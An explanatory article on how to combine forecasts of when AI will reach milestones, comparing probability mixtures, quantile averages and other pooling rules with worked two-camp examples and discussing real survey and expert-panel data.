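# Should a pooled forecast of AI's arrival date have two peaks when forecasters split into camps?

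## What happens when two camps' forecasts are combined into one?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often estimate when AI will first meet some milestone, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody knows that date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates instead of naming one. Some forecasters put most of their probability on the next few years, while others put most of it on the middle of the century or later. People who have to plan around the date usually want a single forecast, and statisticians have several methods for combining many forecasts into one.

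The two simplest ways to combine forecasts are to average their probabilities or to average their dates. The choice can matter a lot when forecasters split into two camps, meaning groups whose forecasts are similar within each group but clearly different between groups. Averaging probabilities can give a curve with two peaks, one for each camp, while averaging dates tends to give a single peak in between, over years that both camps may think unlikely.

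### Reading a forecast

AI's arrival date is the date on which it first meets the milestone, and there are two common ways to draw a forecast of it. A density curve shows the forecaster's probability per year at each date, so the area under it between two dates is the probability that AI arrives between them. A cumulative curve shows the probability that AI has arrived by each date. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets users switch between these two views. The two curves contain the same information, because the height of the density curve at any date is the slope of the cumulative curve at that date.

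A quantile is the date that corresponds to a given cumulative probability. The 10% quantile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will have arrived. The 50% quantile is the median, and arrival is equally likely before or after it. The survival probability is the chance that AI has not arrived by a given date, or one minus the cumulative probability. On the density curve, a peak, or mode, is a local high point, and a trough is the low stretch between two peaks. A curve with two peaks is bimodal. The peak, median and mean fall on the same date on a symmetrical curve with one peak, but they do not all coincide on a bimodal curve.

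Surveys collect points on these curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Half the respondents were given fixed years and supplied probabilities; the other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied dates. For machines that outdo human workers at every task, the pooled 50% date was 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities and 17 years away among those who supplied dates. So even before pooling, a single forecaster's curve depends somewhat on whether the survey asks for probabilities or dates.

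### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

Suppose forecast i has the cumulative curve Fᵢ(t) and the quantile function Qᵢ(p), which is the date at which that curve reaches probability p. Give it a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. To average probabilities, fix a date t and compute

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

This is the mixture, also known as the linear pool. Its density is the same weighted average of the individual densities, so each forecaster's hump appears in the pool at reduced height. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret wᵢ as the probability that forecast i is the true one. With two camps, each camp's weight is then the probability that the camp is right. Grace and colleagues pooled their survey this way, fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the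 curves date by date. The pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

To average dates, fix a probability p and compute

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + …

This is the quantile average. Its older name, Vincentization, comes from a 1912 work by Vincent (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). On a graph with dates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the mixture is the vertical average of the curves and the quantile average is the horizontal one.

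### The two-camp example

In an invented example, the short-timeline camp's forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2031 and a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds of its probability falls between 2029 and 2033. The long-timeline camp's forecast is also normal, with a mean of 2051 and a standard deviation of 8 years. Each camp gets half the weight.

Normal curves simplify the arithmetic, but they leave out the chance that AI never arrives because they place all their probability on dates. A forecaster may well want to include that chance, which creates a problem for the quantile average. Someone who gives "never" a 20% chance has a cumulative curve that levels off at 80%, so there is no 90% date to average. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, note more generally that horizontal (quantile) averaging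 fails wherever an individual cumulative curve is flat. The mixture avoids this problem because it needs only a probability at each date.

In the example itself the quantile average takes one line to work out. The p-quantile of a normal forecast is μ + σz(p), where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and z(p) the matching quantile of the standard normal curve (about −1.28 at 10%, zero at 50%, +1.28 at 90%). Averaging the two camps gives

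Q(p) = ½(2031 + 2051) + ½(2 + 8)z(p) = 2041 + 5z(p),

and that is exactly the quantile function of a normal distribution with mean 2041 and standard deviation 5. It has one peak, and it would have one peak if the camps stood two hundred years apart. The same thing happens, as Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, explain, in any family of curves that differ only in where they sit and how far they stretch: the quantile average of members of the family is another member.

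The standard deviations average here, but the variances (their squares) do not. A summary table in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, by Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), gives the averaged variance for this case, but the paper's worked example correctly combines standard deviations of 10 and 5 into 7.5.

The mixture averages the two camps' probabilities at each date. The short camp gives a 97.7% chance of arrival by 2035 and the long camp gives 2.3%. These average to 50%, so 2035 is the mixture's median. For arrival by 2041, the short camp's probability is nearly 100% and the long camp's is 10.6%, which average to about 55%. The mixture's cumulative probability therefore rises by about five percentage points over those six years, while the quantile average's rises from 12% to 50%.

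The mixture's density has a tall, narrow peak of about 10% per year near 2031. It drops to about 0.6% per year near 2037, then rises to a low, broad peak of 2.5% per year near 2051. If the two camps' forecasts were close enough together, the peaks would merge into one. The mixture and the quantile average both have a mean of 2041, but the mixture's density there is only 1.1% per year, compared with 8% for the quantile average.

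| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 10% and 90% dates | Arrival 2036–2046 | Arrival after 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short camp | 2031 | 2031 | 2 | 2028, 2034 | 0.6% | about 0 |
| Long camp | 2051 | 2051 | 8 | 2041, 2061 | 24% | 13% |
| Mixture | 2041 | 2035 | 11.6 | 2029, 2058 | 12% | 6.5% |
| Quantile average | 2041 | 2041 | 5 | 2035, 2047 | 68% | under 0.01% |

Changing the camps' weights also affects the two pools differently. Raising the short camp's weight from a half to three quarters leaves the mixture's peaks in place, but the early one grows and the late one shrinks. The whole quantile average shifts to a mean of 2036 and narrows to a standard deviation of 3.5. The mixture is awkward to summarize by its median, which sits on the edge of the trough, where the cumulative curve is nearly flat, so a small change in weight can move it a long way. Cutting the short camp's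 weight from 50% to 45% moves the mixture's median from 2035 to 2040, but moves the quantile average's median by only one year.

### Where the mixture's width comes from

A standard deviation of 11.6 may look odd for a pool of two forecasts whose own standard deviations are 2 and 8. The extra width comes from the distance between the camps, and the law of total variance gives the exact amount. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, write the law for a mixture of any number of forecasts. With μ for the mixture's mean, it reads

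variance = Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The leading term is the average variance within the forecasts, and the other is the variance between their means.

To see why it holds, we can calculate the variance directly as the average squared distance from the pooled mean, 2041. The short camp's forecast is centred 10 years from 2041 and has a standard deviation of 2 years, so its average squared distance from 2041 is 10² + 2² = 104. (The cross term vanishes because deviations from the camp's own mean average to zero.) For the long camp, the figure is 10² + 8² = 164. The mixture draws from each camp half the time, so its variance is the average of 104 and 164, which is 134. Of this, (4 + 64)/2 = 34 comes from the spread within the camps and 100 from the distance between them. The pooled standard deviation is √134, or about 11.6 years.

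About three quarters of the mixture's variance therefore comes from disagreement between the camps. If the camps moved further apart but every forecaster kept the same confidence, the average variance within the camps would stay at 34, while the 100 from disagreement would grow with the square of the distance between them. The quantile average's variance doesn't depend on that distance. It is 25, which is lower than even the 34 within the camps, because the square of the average of 2 and 8 is less than the average of their squares.

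None of this is specific to normal curves. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) found that the equally weighted mixture and the simple quantile average always have the same mean, and that the quantile average has the lower variance. To see why, suppose we pick a probability level uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and look up each camp's date at that level. The average of the two dates is a random draw from the quantile average. If we instead toss a fair coin to choose one of the two dates, the result is a random draw from the mixture. The coin toss doesn't change the mean, because each date is equally likely, but it adds variance unless the camps agree on the date at every level.

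In the two-camp example, the camps' dates at level p are 20 + 6z(p) years apart, and the coin shifts the result by half of that, 10 + 3z(p) years, earlier or later. The average square of the shift is 100 + 9 = 109. Adding the quantile average's own variance of 25 gives 134 again.

Fakoor and colleagues point out that a forecast with lower variance is better only if the truth still falls inside its range about as often as the forecast implies. Cooke (2022) warns in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that quantile averages can be overconfident. Tests of accuracy have given mixed results, according to Taylor and Meng.

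### The decade in the middle

The example's starkest figures are for the decade from 2036 to 2046. The short camp gives a 0.6% probability that AI arrives in that decade, and the long camp gives 24%. The mixture gives 12%, halfway between the two, while the quantile average gives 68%.

An average of probabilities cannot do this, because its probability for any stretch of dates lies between the lowest and the highest that any forecaster gives. The quantile average is only sure to stay between the camps' figures for the probability of arrival *by* a given date. It gives 16% by 2036, where the camps give 99% and 3%, and 84% by 2046, where they give practically 100% and 27%. The probability of arrival *between* two dates is the difference between two such numbers, and that difference can fall outside the camps' range. The short camp puts nearly all its probability before 2036 and the long camp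 puts nearly three quarters of its probability after 2046, so averaging their dates concentrates probability in the decade between.

A planner who adopted the quantile average would prepare mainly for a decade that one camp nearly rules out and the other gives about a one-in-four chance. In some cases, it seems sensible for a pooled forecast to put most of its probability where neither camp does. If two people guess the weight of an ox, one too high and one too low, the best estimate is somewhere in between, however confident each of them was. It is less clear that people who disagree by twenty years about AI's arrival date are making that kind of mistake.

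## When does averaging probabilities give two peaks?

A mixture has two peaks only if the camps disagree and are confident enough, relative to the distance between them, to leave a gap in the middle. In the two-camp example, the means are 20 years apart and the standard deviations are only 2 and 8 years, so the gap is wide. If both camps were less certain, their mixture could have a single broad hump even with the means still 20 years apart.

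### How far apart the camps must be

The simplest case has two normal forecasts with equal weights and the same standard deviation σ. Their means are 2a apart, so each lies a distance a from the midpoint. At the midpoint, one curve falls exactly as fast as the other rises, so the mixture has zero slope there. That point could be either a peak or a trough.

A bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. (At distance a from the mean, the second derivative of a normal density is the density times (a² − σ²)/σ⁴.) If the midpoint between the two means is more than σ from each, both curves bend upward there and the mixture has a trough. If it is less than σ from each, both bend downward and the mixture has a peak.

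To check for peaks elsewhere, measure x from the midpoint and set the slope of the mixture to zero. This gives

x = a tanh(ax/σ²),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs through zero and then levels off. The right-hand side leaves zero with a slope of a²/σ². If that slope is one or less, the two sides are equal only at x = 0, and the mixture has a single peak in the middle. If it is more than one, they are also equal at one point on each side, and those two points are the peaks. So the mixture has two peaks only if the means differ by more than two standard deviations, a condition that Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, trace back to work of the 1950s and 1960s. When the means are exactly two standard deviations apart, the mixture is flat on top, as *Adult heights and mixture distributions* points out.

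The condition is stricter than it may sound. The average heights of men and women, for example, are too close together to meet it. For this reason, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, questioned statistics teachers' frequent use of these heights as an example of a curve with two peaks.

Suppose two camps have means of 2031 and 2051. If both have a standard deviation of 8 years, the means need to be more than 16 years apart for the mixture to have two peaks. They are 20 years apart, so the mixture has peaks near 2032 and 2050, at 2.6% per year, with a trough of 2.3% per year at 2041. If both have a standard deviation of 11 years, the means would need to be more than 22 years apart, so the mixture has one peak, of 2.4% per year, at 2041. The probability of arrival between 2036 and 2046 is about 24% in both cases, even though the number of peaks differs.

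### Unequal widths and unequal weights

*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) gives exact conditions for two peaks when camps differ in width or weight. With the example's standard deviations of 2 and 8 years, no choice of weights produces two peaks unless the means are more than 5.1 years apart. With equal weights, the threshold is about 7.9 years, compared with 4 years for two narrow camps and 16 for two broad ones. The narrow camp forms a tall spike that covers few years, so the broad camp forms a separate peak once its centre is clear of the spike.

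Unequal weights can remove a peak. If both camps have a standard deviation of 8 years and their means are 20 years apart, the mixture has two peaks only if each camp has between 38% and 62% of the weight. Outside that range, the smaller camp appears as a shoulder on the larger camp's slope.

In the two-camp example, however, almost any weights produce two peaks. The short camp needs only about 1.7% of the weight to produce its own peak. The long camp's peak is still there when the short camp has 99% of the weight, although its height is then just 0.05% per year. Two peaks are therefore not evidence that the camps are similar in size or equally likely to be right.

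### Long tails and forecasters in between

Forecasts of a waiting time are often lopsided because the event cannot happen in the past. A forecaster's curve for AI's arrival may climb quickly and then trail off over many decades. A long right tail in the forecast of the camp that expects AI sooner adds probability to the trough between the peaks. A similar tail in the other camp's forecast flattens the late peak and moves it earlier than that camp's median. Both effects make two peaks less likely.

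The number of peaks is also harder to predict when the forecasts aren't normal curves. Améndola and colleagues credit Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams with the result that a mixture of normal curves along a single axis never has more peaks than components. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) says that mixtures of other distributions can behave much more strangely, and *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) notes that a single component can have any number of peaks. For example, one forecaster might draw a curve with two peaks because they think AI will come soon if current methods suffice and much later if they don't.

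Forecasters between the camps fill the trough. If both camps again have a standard deviation of 8 years, adding a third group with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2041 removes the trough once that group has about a fifth of the weight.

A mixture of many forecasts also has one peak if every forecaster's bell curve has the same width and their means are spread evenly or cluster around one date, however wide the spread. Two peaks require fewer forecasters in the middle than on either side, not just some at each end.

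A small group of very confident forecasters can produce peaks even when there are no camps. *Introduction to finite mixtures* plots a mixture of five normal curves with evenly spaced means, 2.5 standard deviations apart. The mixture has three peaks, yet a sample of 1,000 draws from it looks like a single cluster. It seems wise to look at the individual forecasts before interpreting the peaks of a pooled AI forecast.

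### The same forecast on two axes

The number of peaks also depends on how we draw the time axis. Suppose each camp's forecast of the wait from today is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the wait follows a normal curve. The short camp's median wait is 4 years and the long camp's is 20. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.75 on the natural log scale, and the two camps have equal weight.

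On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the forecasts are two normal curves with centres ln 20 − ln 4 = 1.61 apart. That is slightly more than twice their standard deviation of 0.75, so the mixture has two peaks, at waits of about 5.5 and 14 years, but the dip between them is less than 2% deep. On an ordinary calendar axis, the same mixture has one peak of 9% per year, at a wait of 2.4 years, and keeps falling after that, to 3.3% per year at 9 years and 2.2% at 14.

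Both drawings are correct. A density is a probability per unit of the axis, and equal steps along a logarithmic axis cover more years at longer waits. A step that lengthens the wait by a tenth covers about five months when the wait is 4 years and two years when it is 20. If f(t) is the density per year at wait t, the density per unit of ln t is t·f(t), and multiplying by t raises the density at late dates relative to early ones. Valadier (2012), in *The Benford phenomenon for random variables. Discussion of Feller's way*, gives the equivalent formula for base-10 logarithms and calls it a "disaster" that a density with one peak on one axis may have several on the other.

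To convert the lognormal camps' densities from the logarithmic axis to the calendar, we divide them by t. This leaves each camp's curve with the same width in ln t but scales it down in proportion to the camp's median wait. The long camp's median is five times the short camp's, so the calendar forecast has as many peaks as if the short camp had 5/6 of the weight and the long camp 1/6. By Ray and Lindsay's condition, curves this close together have two peaks only when each has between 48% and 52% of the weight, so the calendar forecast has one peak.

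Biologists have had the same problem with single-cell measurements. Kim and Sauro (2012, *In search of noise-induced bimodality*) simulated cell signals whose histogram has two clear peaks on a logarithmic axis, but only one peak or a barely visible second one on a linear axis. They describe this as a possible artefact of the transformation and advise care in choosing the scale.

The choice of axis doesn't change any probability. In the lognormal example, the mixture gives a 53% chance of arrival within ten years and a median wait of 8.9 years on either axis. An argument about AI's arrival date should therefore not rest on the number of peaks. Concluding that AI will come early or late but not in between requires naming the dates in between and working out their probability. The mixture's 12% for 2036–2046 in the two-camp example can be used in such an argument because it is the same on any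 axis.

The trough in that example is deep enough to remain after a change of axis, but which peak is taller depends on the axis. If we plot the wait from 2026 on a logarithmic axis, the late peak is taller.

The quantile average has a worse version of this problem, because the choice of axis changes its probabilities. Suppose two lognormal camps have median waits of 4 and 20 years. Averaging their quantiles in years gives a median of 12 years and a 40% chance of arrival within ten years. Averaging the logarithms of those quantiles gives a median of 8.9 years and a 56% chance. The pool has one peak either way, but someone has to choose which scale to use.

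### Multiplying densities, or taking the middle forecast

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' densities where the mixture adds them. With camp weights w₁ and w₂, it is

f(t) ∝ f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂,

rescaled so that the total probability is one. With equal weights this is the geometric mean of the two densities.

When both camps' forecasts are normal curves, the result is also a normal curve, so it has one peak. Its mean is an average of the camps' means, with each camp counted in proportion to its weight divided by its variance. In the two-camp example the variances are 4 and 64, so the short camp counts sixteen times as much as the long camp. The pooled curve has a mean of (16 × 2031 + 2051)/17, or about 2032, and a standard deviation of 2.7 years.

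In the logarithmic pool, the long camp has half the nominal weight but almost no influence. The long camp gives a 92% chance that AI arrives after 2040 and the mixture gives 46%, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.2%. This pool multiplies the camps' densities, so a date gets almost no probability if either camp's density there is practically zero. The short camp's density in 2051 is practically zero, while the long camp's density in 2031 is still 4% of its maximum, so the pooled probability falls mostly on the short camp's dates. Giving the short camp this much influence may be reasonable if its confidence reflects better information, but the pool gives it just as much if it is merely overconfident.

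De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) warn in *Combining probability distributions* that the logarithmic pool depends heavily on its weights. In this case, though, the peak stays before 2041 unless the short camp's weight falls below one seventeenth, or about 6%.

We can also take the median of the forecasters' cumulative curves. At each date, we take the middle value of everyone's probability that AI has arrived. This protects the pool against a few extreme forecasts. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts from many research teams, used this method for more than a year. Taylor and Meng prove that with an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of the probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of the dates.

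With two camps, however, the median treats the smaller one as outliers. Suppose 51 forecasters share the short camp's curve and 50 share the long camp's. The median is then exactly the short camp's forecast, centred on 2031. If one person changes sides, it becomes the long camp's forecast, centred on 2051. Variety within the camps makes this change slightly less abrupt, because the median moves towards the later forecasts in the short camp as that camp's majority shrinks, but it still jumps across the gap between the camps.

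If the camps are evenly split, there are two middle forecasts, one from each camp, and the usual practice is to average them. We again have to choose between averaging their probabilities, which gives the mixture, and averaging their dates, which gives the quantile average.

### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng's own proposal, angular combining, covers a continuous range of methods from the mixture to the quantile average. On a graph of the two camps' cumulative curves, a straight line sloping down to the right crosses each curve once, because the curves rise as the line falls. Averaging the dates and the probabilities of the two crossing points gives one point on the pooled curve. Sliding the line across the graph without changing its slope traces out the rest.

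A vertical line (90°) gives the mixture, and a horizontal line (0°) gives the quantile average. The pooled mean is the same at every angle. Any angle below 90° gives a lower variance than the mixture, and for symmetrical, single-peaked camps of the same shape and width, the variance falls steadily as the line tilts towards the horizontal.

The second peak tends to disappear well before the line is horizontal. In Taylor and Meng's illustration, two normal curves have means three standard deviations apart, and the pool has two peaks only at angles above about 85°. That threshold depends on the scale of the date axis, because stretching the axis changes every slope. Taylor and Meng suggest making the date axis as long as the probability axis and having it cover at least the range from each forecast's 1% date to its 99% date.

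In the two-camp example that range runs from 2026 to 2070. At 77°, where the line takes ten years to fall from 100% to zero, the pool still has two peaks, but they have moved inward to about 2035 and 2048. The trough between them has risen from 0.6% per year to 1.7%. The late peak vanishes at about 64°, where the line takes 21 years to fall. The remaining peak is then near 2038, and it moves to 2041 as the line flattens further.

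| Pooling rule, two-camp example | Peaks | Arrival 2036–2046 | Arrival after 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (90°) | 2031 and 2051 | 12% | 37% |
| Angular, 77° | 2035 and 2048 | 28% | 30% |
| Quantile average (0°) | 2041 | 68% | 16% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2032 | 8% | about 0 |
| Median, short camp in the majority | 2031 | 0.6% | about 0 |
| Median, long camp in the majority | 2051 | 24% | 73% |

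Taylor and Meng recommend choosing the angle by testing it on past forecasts of the same kind. Forecasters of AI's arrival have no earlier arrivals to test against, so they would have to choose an angle on other grounds, as they do when choosing between the mixture and the quantile average.

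## Do AI forecasters really fall into two camps?

The two-camp example is invented, and real forecasters may not split so neatly. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI before 2030, while many academics expect it around mid-century or later. But people who call AI forecasts bimodal can mean three different things, only one of which is that the pooled forecast has two peaks.

### Three distributions that can have two humps

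We could ask every forecaster for their median date and draw a histogram of the answers. Two humps would suggest two camps. We could also ask for the probability that AI arrives by a given year, such as 2050, and draw a histogram of those probabilities. The pooled density differs from both histograms because it is a single forecast, not a count of people.

Two clusters of median dates can merge into a single peak in the mixture of the forecasts if the forecasters are uncertain enough. A histogram of the probabilities they give for one year is easier to misread, because it can have two humps even when there are no camps.

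Suppose the median dates in a large group of forecasters follow a normal curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and each forecaster's own curve is normal with a standard deviation of 5 years. A forecaster whose median is 2040 gives a 98% chance of arrival by 2050, and one whose median is 2060 gives 2%. About a third of the group gives less than 10%, another third gives more than 90%, and the rest are spread between. A histogram of these probabilities has a peak at each end, but the mixture of the forecasters' curves is a normal curve with one peak and a standard deviation of √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8 years.

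In a group like this, the answers for the central year cluster near 0% and 100% whenever the median dates are more spread out than each forecaster's own forecast. If the two spreads are equal, the answers are distributed evenly from 0% to 100%.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known evidence of polarised forecasts comes from the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey's answers about two milestones in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In the survey, high-level machine intelligence means machines that outdo human workers at every task. Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build a machine that does the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

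Adamczewski drew histograms of the probabilities that respondents gave for particular years. For full automation of labour by 2040 or 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed a big cluster near zero and another near one. The answers about high-level machine intelligence did not cluster strongly in this way for any year.

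Some of the clustering may come from curve fitting. Each respondent supplied only three points, so the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 come from curves fitted to those points. Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which have two adjustable parameters and can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Errors like this push probabilities towards the ends of the histogram. But Adamczewski found that more flexible curves barely change the pooled forecast, so poor fits are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

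The pooled forecasts have no obvious second peak, which would appear as a period when the yearly gain in probability rises again. The mixture for full automation of labour reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843, so it gains about 0.7 percentage points a year until 2051, 0.5 from then until 2110, and 0.04 after that. The mixture for high-level machine intelligence gains about 2.5 points a year between 2027 and 2031, 1.9 from then until 2047, and 0.5 from then until 2110. These few points can't rule out a small bump, but they show that forecasters' probabilities can cluster near zero and one without producing a large late peak in the pool.

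Wording had a surprisingly large effect. The pooled 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2110 for all occupations, even though the two milestones sound almost the same and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks. This 63-year gap is three times the distance between the camps in the two-camp example, and it comes from one survey of one profession.

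Asking for dates instead of probabilities also shifted the answers. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median answer for the automation of retail sales jobs was a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those who gave dates put the 50% point earlier. Anyone who pooled the two groups' answers without knowing this might see two camps, even though the questionnaire had produced much of the difference.

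The survey also shows how a quantile average can go wrong. Among respondents who supplied dates for full automation of labour, the median 50% date was 70 years away, but the mean was 784,000 years away because a few people gave enormous numbers. Adamczewski rejected averaging dates for this reason and took medians instead. With real answers, then, a quantile average might land far beyond both camps instead of between them.

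### What the expert panel shows

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy.

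For most numerical questions, each expert gives 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The researchers fit a curve to these three numbers, using a beta distribution if the quantity is bounded on both sides and a gamma distribution if it is bounded on only one. They then average the fitted densities into a mixture, with weights that can adjust for who took part. The mixture's tails are less reliable than its middle because the experts give no quantiles below 25% or above 75%.

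The law of total variance splits the mixture's variance into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between them. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. In the two-camp example, disagreement accounts for about 75%.

The 51% share of variance that comes from disagreement doesn't show whether forecasters fall into camps. If there were two equally large camps with normal forecasts of the same width, the mixture would have two peaks exactly when disagreement accounted for more than half the variance. (This is equivalent to each camp's mean lying more than one standard deviation of its forecast from the midpoint.) But in the invented group whose median dates follow a single bell curve, disagreement accounts for 90% of the variance, and the mixture still has one peak. The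 51% also covers questions about quantities such as electricity use, investment and benchmark scores, none of which asked for an arrival date.

One question in the second round came closer, asking for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert said 60%. A quarter said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more, while the most sceptical tenth said 15% or less and the most confident tenth said 95% or more. Those answers are spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, with no sign of clusters at the ends. Murphy and colleagues also compared the four professional groups and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce, so any camps among these experts don't follow professional lines.

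Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel made its first forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

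Without the condition, these dates would be later. Someone with the median expert's views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

We also can't tell from the dates whether the experts split. LEAP normally reports the median answer at each probability level, so the range from 2039 to 2065 describes how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. If 60% of them clustered around one date and 40% around another, the median would fall within the larger group and wouldn't show that the smaller one existed.

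LEAP also asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and their average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers noticed the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecast of how many panelists will hold an opinion is little evidence of how likely that opinion is to be right.

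### The forecasters with early dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the earliest forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026 that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, had previously given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The group moved its forecasts earlier after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

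Company leaders also give early dates, though these vary. Murphy and colleagues collected several. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. Most of these are single dates or short ranges, so we can't tell how much probability each leader leaves for later decades.

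Forecasters who publish full distributions disagree less than their medians suggest. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) compares three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their curves overlapped a lot. Each curve had an early peak and a long right tail, and Ord describes them as one shape stretched by different amounts. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

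Curves like these can pool into a single early peak, as the two lognormal forecasts did on the calendar axis.

Ord also describes Kokotajlo's more recent forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but it includes a 10% chance that the wait will be longer than 25 years. The short camp in the two-camp example gives practically no chance to a wait that long. Amodei fits that camp better, since in early 2025 he called his milestone "almost certainly no later than 2030".

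### Different milestones and different years

Forecasters often disagree less than their dates suggest because they are forecasting different things. The table lists several median dates with their milestones. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gives its date assuming no slowdown or catastrophe.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that make human ones unnecessary, if there is no slowdown | 2027 |
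| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 |
| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
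| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

An AI company could automate its own research well before AI outperforms professionals in law, accounting and every other office job, so the same person could give 2027 for the milestone at the top of the table and a much later date for the one at the bottom without contradicting themselves. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because Sentinel's milestone is harder than LEAP's, yet its date is 11 years earlier than the one from LEAP's experts. Sentinel's assumption that nobody slows AI down may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

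Forecasts made at different times can also look like separate camps. 80,000 Hours reports that superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance by 2029 using the same definition. The 19-year gap therefore reflects more than three years of news as well as disagreement between people. As recently as 2020, Metaculus forecasters put AGI 50 years away.

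Forecasts now go out of date even faster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main exception and were only slightly too optimistic. The LEAP experts gave their dates about six months before the AI Futures Project's update, so the 23-year gap between them may shrink when LEAP asks again. Comparing forecasts of the same milestone made in the same month would be fairer, but the table contains only one such pair, LEAP's experts and superforecasters, whose medians are three years apart.

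### Disagreements that aren't about dates

Some people don't fit either camp because they disagree about what AI's arrival would do. Murphy and colleagues quote a LEAP expert who argued that even surprisingly rapid advances in AI would be slow to improve many fields because of unexpected barriers.

The same forecaster might give an early date for an AI that can do most research tasks and a much later one for an AI that transforms the economy. If a survey asked only about "the arrival of transformative AI", they could end up in either camp depending on how they read the question.

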